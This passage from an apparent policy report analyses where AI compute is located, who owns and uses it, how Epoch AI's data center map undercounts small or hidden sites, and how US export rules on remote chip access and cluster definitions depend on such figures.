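| Method | 1-second steps | 5-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 183 Gbit/s | 37 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 3.0 Gbit/s | 0.59 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit communication | 0.75 Gbit/s | 0.15 Gbit/s |

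If bandwidth grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with a trillion parameters and five-second steps would need 7,400 gigabits per second with the ordinary method, but only 30 with the method that uses the least bandwidth. Three ordinary 10-gigabit business connections would be enough, so the company wouldn't have to lay fiber. This is a big extrapolation, since a trillion-parameter model would be about 80 times the size of the one Google DeepMind trained.

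If it holds, a company could train a large model across linked data centers that are each too small for the map to include, using connections that look like any other customer's. I know of no evidence that a company has done this with a frontier model.

Some groups go further and train models over the public internet on computers that many different people own. At the end of 2025, the largest such pretraining runs trained models with 8 to 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that these runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest training runs at the time, such as the one for Grok 4.

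The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, was training a model with 72 billion parameters. Its throughput was about 1/300 of Fairwater Atlanta's. At the 30 percent utilization that Epoch AI assumed for Fairwater, this throughput corresponds to roughly 1,500 H100e, so leaving the whole network off the map would make no noticeable difference.

These runs have been growing by a factor of about 20 a year, compared with 5 for frontier training. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because the networks would struggle to attract enough chips. It thinks they could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, based on comparisons with the volunteer computing project Folding@home and the Bitcoin network.

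### Inference and reinforcement learning

Much of the work AI chips do doesn't require sites to exchange gradients. The clearest case is inference, which means running a finished model. A group of servers with a copy of the model can answer requests on its own, so a company can add capacity wherever it finds power.

Reinforcement learning is in between. The model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is a form of inference. A site that only generates attempts has to receive an updated model from time to time and send back text, which is tiny compared with gradients.

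The updates don't need to arrive quickly either. Epoch AI explains that sites often generate attempts with a model that is two to five updates old. So chips can keep working while the next version is on its way.

The company Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines generated attempts, using four times as much compute as the machines that did the training. At 16 bits per parameter, a model of that size is 64 gigabytes, so it would take less than nine minutes to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection.

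Work that is easy to spread across sites could take up a large share of future training, which would reduce companies' need to keep all their chips in one place. Epoch AI expects that much of the compute in a 10 GW cluster would in practice go to generating training data and reinforcement learning attempts, which are easier to spread out than pretraining. Microsoft also describes training as a mix of workloads that it can distribute among its sites.

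### Why companies still build huge campuses

So far, companies have kept building larger individual sites. Epoch AI found that the record for compute at one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 set the record in September 2024 with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, and Colossus 2 now holds it with the equivalent of 1.1 million. Epoch AI also found that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months. Power has grown more slowly because newer chips do more computing per megawatt.

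The exact growth rate is uncertain because it comes from only ten records. When Epoch AI varied the estimates to account for errors, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. Two of the records, both set at Prometheus in early 2026, now look doubtful because Epoch AI's later power figures for that site are too low to support them. Removing them wouldn't change the overall picture much, since New Carlisle also set records around the same time.

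One reason to concentrate chips is that they can communicate much faster within a site than between sites. At Fairwater, each chip can exchange 800 gigabits per second with chips in other racks. In Epoch AI's 10 GW scenario, a 6-petabit-per-second link between sites, shared among a site's chips, gives each one about 37 gigabits per second. Microsoft chose a two-story design for Fairwater to keep the cables short.

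A single campus is also easier to manage. Epoch AI points out that linked sites have more points of failure, need permits from more authorities, and might not suit a future training method that requires more communication. It expects companies to get as much power as they can at each site and spread out only when they have no better option.

Companies may have to spread capacity over smaller sites more often as clusters grow. Utilities can be reluctant to invest heavily for one customer whose demand might disappear. According to Epoch AI, requests for grid connections of 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process. This delay gives companies a good reason to look for smaller connections.

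### Whether the share of small sites is rising

Growth in the largest site doesn't show whether AI compute is becoming more concentrated, because total AI compute is growing about as fast. Both double about every seven months, with the figure for total compute coming from *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's estimates. New Carlisle had about 3 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and Colossus 2 has about 3 percent now. The combined share of the five largest sites rose from roughly 10 percent to 12 percent. This suggests slightly more concentration, but the estimates aren't precise enough to be sure.

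The share of compute at sites below 100 MW could fall even if no small site closes, because some sites will pass 100 MW as companies expand them. For the share to rise, companies would have to add small sites quickly enough to make up for this.

Changes in the map's coverage aren't yet a good test of whether capacity is shifting to smaller sites. Epoch AI estimated coverage at 26 percent for the end of March 2026. It was 44 percent with 86 sites in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and is 46 percent with 96 sites now. Much of the rise comes from more searching. If researchers were confident that they had found nearly every site above 100 MW, a fall in coverage would suggest that small sites' share of capacity was growing.

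Company reports could provide earlier evidence. CoreWeave's next annual report may give its active power and number of data centers, as the last one did. If the average power per data center is well above 20 MW, the company is moving toward larger sites. Similar figures from other neoclouds would show whether CoreWeave is typical.

The most direct test would be to randomly sample permits for data centers under 100 MW in a state with good records, such as Virginia. Researchers could investigate which of those buildings contain AI chips and repeat the exercise a year later. They would still struggle with shared buildings and refitted halls, but their estimate wouldn't depend on which sites made the news.

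## Tenants hidden behind landlords and cloud providers

Even a complete list of AI data centers wouldn't show which AI companies use them. Several companies can stand between the landowner and the lab that runs its models there, and a public document usually names only one or two of them.

### From landowner to AI lab

Public records tend to be clearer about who rents a data center than about who uses the chips inside, as at a site in Marble, North Carolina. In June 2024 Core Scientific, the cryptocurrency miner that also converted the Denton site, announced that it would provide about 70 MW there to CoreWeave. By May 2026 it had handed over the whole site, with about 65 MW of power that it bills to CoreWeave, according to Globaïa's copy of Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI is therefore confident that CoreWeave owns the chips, but it labels its listing of OpenAI as the user "speculative". Core Scientific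 can disclose its own customer, but it may not know whose models run on CoreWeave's chips.

Different documents tend to name different companies in the chain:

| Role | Where the name is most likely to appear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Property records | MZX Tech, an xAI affiliate, in Southaven |
| Developer | Planning filings and tax-break applications | EdgeConneX in Union City, Georgia |
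| Operator | Air permits | Vantage in Sterling, Virginia |
| Chip owner | The landlord's securities filings, or the owner's own statements | CoreWeave in Marble |
| User | Announcements by the AI lab or its supplier | OpenAI in Abilene |

Two documents for the same project can also name different companies. In Union City, near Atlanta, a state planning filing lists a Texas engineering firm, Burr Computer Environments, as the developer of a 324 MW campus. A month earlier, EdgeConneX had obtained a $75 million tax break for the project, and a third company, TA Realty, is a partner. They are building the campus for Microsoft, as Microsoft confirmed to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Anyone searching for Microsoft as the developer or tax break recipient would have missed the project. Land purchases were a better lead because Microsoft had bought the site itself.

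Epoch AI's map has fields for the chip owner, users, investors, construction companies and energy companies, but none for the landlord or the operator. It lists construction companies for 6 of 96 sites and investors for 10. The data also includes 248 records of chips at particular sites and dates, of which 88 percent list an owner and 65 percent list a user.

### Code names, confidentiality agreements and single-purpose companies

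A large data center needs land, permits and often a tax break long before it opens, so companies that want secrecy have to get through several public processes without using their names.

The simplest way to hide a tenant is to use a code name. The QTS campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, home to Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, started as "Project Excalibur", and another proposed campus in the same county is called "Project Rita". If the documents still give an address and a floor area, researchers can start watching the site and add the tenant's name later. Epoch AI still uses the name Project Osmium for a Microsoft campus in Iowa that has been running since 2021.

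A company can also ask its landlord, its contractors or local officials to sign a confidentiality agreement, a contract not to reveal the company's identity or plans. Outsiders often can't tell whether such an agreement exists. When The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked about Fairwater Atlanta, QTS replied that it does not disclose customers, and the Fayette County Development Authority declined to comment. But the newspaper still got the city's building records through an open records request.

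The third method is to use a single-purpose company, which owns one property or carries out one project. Investors and lenders often want their money tied to a particular building, and a separate company makes that easier, so secrecy may not be the purpose. Outsiders may not recognize the name on the deed until someone connects it to the parent company, as reporters did with MZX Tech within about a week.

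These companies also make ownership harder to define. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a developer or outside investors may co-own some of the computing credited to a technology company, often through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle (a single-purpose company). This applies to some of xAI's data centers and will apply to Meta's planned Hyperion site. Epoch AI wants to know who controls the compute, so it assigns ownership informally and recommends against using its figures to determine what technology companies own financially.

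### How Fairwater Atlanta's tenant became known

For most of Fairwater Atlanta's construction, the public had no confirmation that it was Microsoft's.

| Date | Event | Company identified |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Project Excalibur becomes public | QTS, as developer |
| April 2023 | Land clearing begins | None |
| May 2025 | Fayetteville issues a certificate of occupancy for the first building | None |
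| September 25, 2025 | The city issues a construction completion certificate | None |
| November 2025 | Microsoft announces a Fairwater site near Atlanta | Microsoft, as tenant |
| By July 2026 | Epoch AI lists the site's users as "likely" | OpenAI and Microsoft |

Even in November 2025, a Microsoft spokesperson would tell The Atlanta Journal-Constitution only that the site was in Fayetteville. The newspaper found the building by elimination. City records showed only one suitable site with permission for data center occupancy, on the 615 acres that QTS had bought for $154 million. The site's two occupancy certificates were the only ones of their kind the city had issued in five years, and their dates fit Microsoft's statement that the facility began operating in October.

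This is strong evidence, but the method depended on Fayetteville having only one candidate. In Northern Virginia, the country's largest data center market, the same clue could have fit many buildings.

Thirty-one months passed between the first land clearing and Microsoft's announcement. During that time, researchers could have measured the site's cooling equipment as it went up, but they would have had to guess which chips it would use. The first two buildings had 321 MW of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to 388,000 H100e because it knows Microsoft uses Nvidia chips there. If researchers had assumed the tenant was Google and used the ratio of H100e to IT power at Google's Waltham Cross site in England, which opened around the same time, they would have estimated about 452,000 H100e. Amazon's ratio at its New Carlisle campus would have given about 253,000.

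OpenAI's role is still unconfirmed, and Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much of the site it might use.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on a US stock exchange must report contracts that are important to investors, though they can sometimes leave out the customer's name. These reports are among the best sources on tenants because they can give a lease's power, delivery date and price.

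They work especially well for small landlords with very large tenants. One lease can make up much of Core Scientific's business, so its investors want to know about it in detail. A single lease matters much less to Blackstone, the investment company that owns QTS, and this may be one reason the Fayetteville tenant stayed hidden for so long.

Filings can also show that a building has no tenant. This is hard to establish from the outside, since an unleased building can look the same in a satellite image as one with a secret tenant. Core Scientific is planning a second building in Muskogee, Oklahoma, with 82.5 MW. It expects initial delivery in late 2027 but has not leased the building, according to Globaïa's copy of the data. Amazon bought a data center campus in Berwick, Pennsylvania, for $650 million in March 2024, according to a filing by the power company Talen. The first building's shell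 had been finished more than a year earlier, when the campus did not yet have a tenant.

A landlord's statement that a building is ready doesn't prove that the tenant is using it. TeraWulf leases two buildings at Lake Mariner in New York State to Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42. In February 2026, TeraWulf reported that half of the second building was operational and that the other half would follow in March. Epoch AI counts the whole building from March 31. But in a drone video from May 8, the building's cooling fans weren't moving, which suggests that the chips weren't running, or perhaps that Core42 hadn't installed them yet.

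The same site shows that a map can list an intermediary before it lists the user. Epoch AI's original entry named Fluidstack, and Anthropic appeared as a user by the time Epoch AI had split the entry in two. The entry for Core42's part also lists Google as an investor, but not as the owner or user of the chips there. A company can therefore invest in a site without running AI work on it.

Cloud companies sometimes tell investors about a site without naming the user. On an earnings call on September 10, 2026, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk said that six of the eight Abilene buildings, totaling 618 MW, "have now been delivered to the customer". That total supports Epoch AI's figure of 103 MW per building, since it is exactly six times as large. The customer was already known because OpenAI had publicized the project. At a less famous site, the same statement would have confirmed the power without identifying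 the user.

Nvidia's annual report mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words and almost certainly uses more Nvidia compute through cloud services than any other AI developer. Companies often disclose customers that bring in more than 10 percent of revenue, but Nvidia's wording is too vague to show whether this company passed that level. The report also gives no location, so it helps estimate OpenAI's total compute but not map the data centers OpenAI uses.

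### Why the chip owner is often not the user

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google until 2026, when it added SpaceX and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's ownership data lists rented chips under the cloud company, so a ranking of chip owners makes these two labs look tiny, even though they are among the world's largest users of AI compute.

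Epoch AI points out that Microsoft gets some of its compute from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. At a 50 MW site in Vineland, New Jersey, the neocloud Nebius owns the chips and Microsoft is the likely user. If Microsoft rents those chips out again, the company that runs AI work on them doesn't appear on the map.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, uses its own chips and rents some out. Its customers include Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, Epoch AI reports. That is more than twice the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025.

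A deal like this can change who uses a huge data center without any visible change to the building. Colossus 1 belongs in SpaceX's total for chips owned and in Anthropic's total for chips used, so adding one company's owned compute to another's used compute can count the same chips twice.

A lab can also be hidden inside the company that owns the data center. Outsiders know that Google owns the chips in its data centers, but not how many of them Google DeepMind gets. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as recommendation systems. Some of the cloud half runs DeepMind's models for business customers. A company can change this split without signing a contract, so there may be no document for researchers to find.

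### How much compute each lab uses

Despite these problems, Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five leading labs were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025:

| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
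| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

If chips take one quarter to install, roughly 16 million H100e were running, and the medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of that total. The intervals are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta because their parent companies don't publish how they divide their chips. SpaceXAI's interval is the narrowest because it mostly used two well-known sites of its own.

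The estimate for OpenAI has the best foundation because it is the only one of these labs that has directly disclosed its power capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's suppliers bought each generation of Nvidia chips in the same proportions as everyone else, allowing for a delay in installation. It then converts the power added each year into chips, much as it does for a single site.

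As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from typical rental prices and OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which was $16.3 billion in 2025. This gives 1.64 million H100e, within 6 percent of the main estimate. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000.

The estimate of Anthropic's capacity is less certain. It starts from an OpenAI memo to investors that put the figure at 1.4 GW, and OpenAI, as a competitor, might benefit from making Anthropic look small. By the memo's figures, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power, but it reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests several possible explanations, including that Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

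The estimates for the two labs also count different compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their cloud services, and Epoch AI includes the compute used for this because Anthropic pays for it. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, but Epoch AI leaves out that compute because OpenAI didn't pay for it. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25 percent, to nearly 2.2 million H100e.

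### Comparing the map with OpenAI's own figure

OpenAI's disclosure lets readers test how much of one lab's computing the map can locate. Six sites where Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a user were running at the end of 2025. These sites give only a subtotal, since the map may also credit OpenAI with others.

| Site | Chip owner | Confidence that OpenAI is a user | IT power, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
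| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | Confident | 206 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Likely | 321 MW |
| Goodyear, Arizona | Microsoft | Likely | 85–206 MW |
| Project Osmium, Iowa | Microsoft | Speculative | 190 MW |
| Øvrebø, Norway | CoreWeave | Speculative | 42 MW |
| Chester, Virginia | CoreWeave | Speculative | 27 MW |
| **Total** | | | **871–992 MW** |

The range for Goodyear comes from its chips. The site had 58,302 H100s by January 2025, and its entry also includes 58,121 B200s, which may or may not have been running by December:

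H100s = 58,302 × 1.275 kW × 1.14 = 85 MW

B200s = 58,121 × 1.833 kW × 1.14 = 121 MW

The six sites account for 46 to 52 percent of OpenAI's 1.9 GW if their confidence labels are ignored. Only Abilene is labeled "confident", and it provides 11 percent. Abilene and the "likely" sites together provide 32 to 39 percent.

The "speculative" labels deserve little weight. Epoch AI applies the same label to OpenAI at CoreWeave's sites in Norway, Virginia, Georgia, North Carolina and Oklahoma, which suggests that it inferred them from OpenAI's general relationship with CoreWeave rather than from evidence about each building. OpenAI certainly rents from CoreWeave, but so do others, including Meta. If OpenAI used all four CoreWeave sites that the map shows as running at the end of 2025, the total would rise by another 135 MW.

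The total could also be too high, because the table counts all the power at each site, although Microsoft also uses Goodyear and probably Fairwater Atlanta. If OpenAI had only half the capacity at the three Microsoft sites, the six sites would account for 30 to 33 percent of its disclosed power. Microsoft may also use some of its share to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, and OpenAI probably didn't include that power in the 1.9 GW.

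The comparison may also mix two kinds of power. The map's figures are for IT power, and Epoch AI puts a 90 percent probability on OpenAI's figure being IT power too, partly because OpenAI would otherwise have surprisingly little compute. If OpenAI meant total facility power, a peak PUE of 1.4 would reduce its IT power to 1.36 GW, and the six sites would cover 64 to 73 percent of it. Timing could also explain some of the difference. OpenAI's chart marks the 2025 figure as an estimate, and Epoch AI counts the second Abilene building, with 103 MW, from only a week before the end of the year.

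Part of the roughly 0.9 to 1.0 GW difference may be at sites already on the map under another name or with no user listed, so the difference isn't a measure of secret data centers. Two Microsoft sites in San Antonio together had 94 MW at the end of 2025 and no listed user, and a QTS campus near Richmond, Virginia, had 144 MW and no known chip owner. If OpenAI was using all three, they would account for about a quarter of the difference. Newer Stargate sites can't have contributed much. For example, Epoch AI found no large-scale data center construction at the Lordstown, Ohio, site in February 2026.

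Dividing OpenAI's capacity by date gives a better idea of where the gap is:

| | OpenAI's disclosed power | At the six sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 600 MW | 122–207 MW | 20–34% |
| Added in 2025 | 1,300 MW | 664–870 MW | 51–67% |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about when the Goodyear chips started running. If the user labels are right, the map locates at least half of the capacity OpenAI added in 2025 but only a fifth to a third of what it had before. That fits the map's focus on newer sites. Much of the missing capacity could therefore be in older Microsoft data centers, where OpenAI's chips share buildings with ordinary cloud servers.

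The test is less independent for the other labs. The two Colossus sites held about 550,000 of SpaceXAI's estimated 615,000 H100e, but that estimate is based on those same sites. Anthropic probably had between 470,000 and 670,000 H100e at Amazon's campuses in Indiana and Mississippi, or 39 to 56 percent of its estimated total. That total depends on OpenAI's memo, so a mismatch could come from an error in the memo as easily as from a gap in the map.

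## What the gaps do to figures used in policy

Governments use estimates of AI compute to compare countries, write export rules and plan for electricity demand. They mostly need totals and shares, which researchers have to work out from an incomplete list of sites or from estimates of sales. These figures can be badly wrong even if every entry on the list is right.

### Why uneven coverage is worse than low coverage

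Suppose country A has 160 units of AI compute and country B has 100. Researchers find half of A's compute but only a fifth of B's, perhaps because A publishes its permits.

| | Country A | Country B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual compute | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| Coverage | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| Compute found | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Apparent share | 80% | 20% | |
| True share | 62% | 38% | |

Country A seems to have 80 percent of the compute but really has about 62 percent, because the researchers found a larger fraction of the compute in A than in B. Low coverage doesn't distort shares if it is the same in every country. If the researchers had found only a tenth of the compute in each country, they would have listed 16 units in A and 10 in B, and A's share would have been about 62 percent.

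Correcting a share takes two coverage figures:

True share = apparent share × overall coverage / coverage in that country

Country A = 80% × 38.5% / 50% = 61.5%

More searching can increase the error. If the researchers raise their coverage of A to 75 percent and find nothing new in B, overall coverage goes up from 38 to 54 percent, but A's apparent share rises to 86 percent. Epoch AI's map could have this problem, because its researchers have searched the United States most thoroughly.

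### American and Chinese shares in the 2025 data

Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance in their dataset of AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, but they judged the distribution "broadly representative".

Their coverage varied widely by company and chip. They found 43 percent of Meta's H100s but about 5 percent of Google's, 3 percent of ByteDance's comparable chips and none of Tencent's. They also counted none of Nvidia's H20s, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market. They found 30,000 H20s that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek likely owns, but left them out because they weren't sure the chips were all in one place.

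Some of these omissions are large compared with what the dataset contains. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate of 1 million H20s, each with about a seventh of an H100's raw speed. Together these would be about 143,000 H100e, more than the 110,000 H100e of all the Chinese systems in the dataset. The researchers had also found 95,000 of Google's more than 4 million TPUs.

Gaps on both sides partly cancel out, but it's unclear by how much. The table shows the effect of varying one country's coverage from 10 to 20 percent, the paper's range, while keeping all other countries at 15 percent.

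| Coverage of the US | Coverage of China | US share | China's share | US lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 75% | 15% | 5 times |
| 10% | 20% | 84% | 8% | 10 times |
| 20% | 10% | 63% | 25% | 2.5 times |

The United States is far ahead in every case, but China's share could be anywhere from 8 to 25 percent.

Pilz and colleagues compared their Chinese data with a total from the market research firm IDC. By that measure, they had covered 20 percent of China's computing performance at the end of 2024. They found no reliable total for any other country, so they could not check directly whether their coverage of the United States was similar.

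Still, the Chinese figure narrows the range. If overall coverage was 10 to 20 percent and coverage of China was 20 percent, the formula above gives China a true share of 7.5 to 15 percent. IDC's total probably includes systems too small for the dataset, which would make China's share even lower. The published 15 percent is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, unless IDC missed a lot of compute, such as smuggled chips.

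The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. The American systems were 4.8 times as powerful as the Chinese ones in 16-bit arithmetic, but 7.7 times as powerful in H100e (850,000 against 110,000). The paper gives the H100e ratio as "almost 9 times", which doesn't match its rounded figures. The lead may be larger in H100e partly because the researchers often had a performance figure for a Chinese system but no chip type, so they couldn't credit it with a faster 8-bit speed.

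Because the data include so few systems, one site can also shift a country's share. Colossus 1 in Memphis had slightly more 16-bit performance than all the Chinese systems combined. If the researchers had missed it, the American share would have been 70 percent and the Chinese share 19 percent.

The data are "broadly representative" enough to support the claim that the United States has several times as much AI compute as China, but they can't show whether China's share is 8 percent or 15 percent.

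### Where chips are, who owns them and who uses them

Epoch AI later estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American hyperscalers owned over 70 percent. Epoch AI thinks China's share has fallen, but the drop from 15 to 5 percent doesn't measure that decline, because the 15 percent covers systems located in China and the 5 percent covers chips that Chinese companies own.

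Epoch AI's ownership estimate starts with Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers, including sales of chips made for that market, and adds all of Huawei's Ascend chips. This method avoids the gaps in the map because it doesn't depend on finding data centers, but it leaves out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Epoch AI estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e have been smuggled into China. Nvidia sold these chips to somebody, so the world total should already include them under other owners. Counting them as China's would raise its share of that total from 5.5 percent to between 7 and 13.5 percent.

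Rented chips are harder to count. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). American officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

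If Singapore-based Megaspeed buys a chip, installs it in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese company, the chip counts toward Malaysia's total by location, Singapore's by ownership and China's by use. All three totals would be correct, but adding the compute located in Malaysia to the compute used by Chinese companies would count the chip twice.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. Even one large campus could make a noticeable difference. The DayOne Nusajaya site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, has 473 MW of IT power and is the fifth largest on Epoch AI's map. Epoch AI's summary names the owners of the four larger sites but not who owns or uses the chips at Nusajaya.

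At the compute-to-power ratios of Colossus 1 and Fairwater Atlanta, 473 MW would support 340,000 to 570,000 H100e, equal to 30 to 51 percent of the total compute Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. An estimate of Chinese compute use could therefore change a lot depending on who rents this site.

The figure a government needs depends on the risk it is worried about. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026. To estimate how much compute a similar attack could destroy, a government needs to know where the chips are.

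Location also matters for legal control, because a host government can use its own laws to demand data or changes in operations. But a government that wants to know which companies can train powerful models has to look at how data centers are used. Brookings argues that the United States should decide which kinds of work companies can run in which countries, and under what conditions, rather than whether AI data centers should be abroad at all.

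### The new US rule on remote access

For years, US export controls focused on where companies shipped chips. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes the result as a loophole that let Chinese companies use advanced chips remotely even though the United States restricted sales of those chips to China. A new interim final rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took effect on November 19, 2026, although the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

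The first of the rule's two main parts requires suppliers to get a license to provide advanced chips for any data center that they know will give "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after it has received the chips. Data centers that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

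Second, exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The remote access rule also exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies.

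"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Threshold = 12,000,000 / 15,832 = about 760 H100s

These chips would need about 1.1 MW of IT power. With newer GB200 systems, about 300 chips, or just over four racks, would reach the threshold. The xAI cluster in Atlanta is 15 times the threshold, but installing it did not visibly change the outside of the building.

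Public maps are therefore of little use for finding violations. A site at Epoch AI's usual minimum size of 100 MW has about 130 times the threshold amount of compute. A map might help officials choose which large sites to ask about, but they would need customer records to learn who rents the chips.

The rule should give the government some of those records. ABC News reports that overseas data centers serving companies from the restricted countries must identify their end users. This is the information public maps most often lack, but researchers will benefit only if the government publishes some of it. Because suppliers need a license only when they have "knowledge" of the use, a chain of intermediaries could still hide a customer.

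The legality of earlier rentals is unsettled. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that had already served such customers. It is harder to tell how many chips will move or change users under the rule, because some deals may have been lawful all along and some customers may qualify for the exemption.

The United States had already tried to control remote access through chip buyers. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the terms for exporting certain chips to China. The conditions in the Federal Register require buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. They also limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to customers in the United States. Exports under these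 terms could raise China's share of owned compute above the 5 percent estimated for the end of 2025.

ABC News reports that the US House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that senators have proposed requiring the Commerce Department to track AI chips. A separate House bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). These voluntary reports could provide useful leads, but nobody could calculate a total from them, because providers with a lot to hide would have little reason to report.

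### Laws that define a cluster by place

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined the computing clusters that had to be reported partly by physical location. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster whose machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

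The threshold equals about 50,500 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic:

10²⁰ / (1.979 × 10¹⁵) = 50,500

In 16-bit arithmetic, where the H100 is half as fast, it would take 101,000 of them. The order didn't specify the number of bits, so a company with 75,000 H100s could have reached either answer.

A company could also have stayed below the threshold by spreading its chips out. One million H100e split equally among 20 sites would be 50,000 per site, just under the limit. At Fairwater Atlanta's ratio of compute to power, each site would need only 41 MW. Together the sites would be as large as Abilene, but none would meet the definition.

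Whether a company had to report would have depended largely on what counted as a single data center. Meta's Prometheus site has 27 buildings and would be well above the threshold if counted as one data center. If officials had counted each building separately and the chips were evenly spread, Meta would have had nothing to report until the whole site passed 1.36 million H100e, more than any site on Epoch AI's map has.

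Each of Microsoft's two Fairwater sites would have been large enough to report. But the order would have treated them as separate clusters even if Microsoft used them for the same training run. It also required whoever acquired, developed or possessed a cluster to report it, so a report might not have shown which AI company was renting the chips. A separate part of the order covered companies that trained very large models.

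The 2026 remote access rule partly avoids this problem by adding up computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster explains that these are sites whose connections let them work as one system, for example by dividing up jobs and copying data to each other. The distance between sites doesn't matter, but regulators have to learn how a company uses its network, and neither satellite images nor Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb can help with that. A provider might also keep several small sites unlinked so that each stays under the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to keep computing for customers from the restricted countries separate.

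Other current laws don't define a cluster. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

A small cluster can pass these thresholds if it runs for long enough. xAI's Atlanta cluster has less than a quarter of the speed that the 2023 order required. At 30 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, it would reach the Californian threshold in less than six months:

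10²⁶ / (2.27 × 10¹⁹ × 0.3) = 14.7 million seconds = 170 days

It would pass the European threshold in 17 days. A law based on training compute would cover the resulting model whether the developer used one site or twenty, and whether it owned or rented the chips.

But such a law depends on developers to calculate and disclose their training compute, and an outsider can't easily check the figure without knowing which chips they used. It also isn't designed to count computing capacity, so a company could run finished models on a million chips without training a model above the threshold. Revenue is easier to verify from a company's accounts, but a well-funded startup can use a huge cluster before it has many customers.

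### Electricity figures and compulsory reporting

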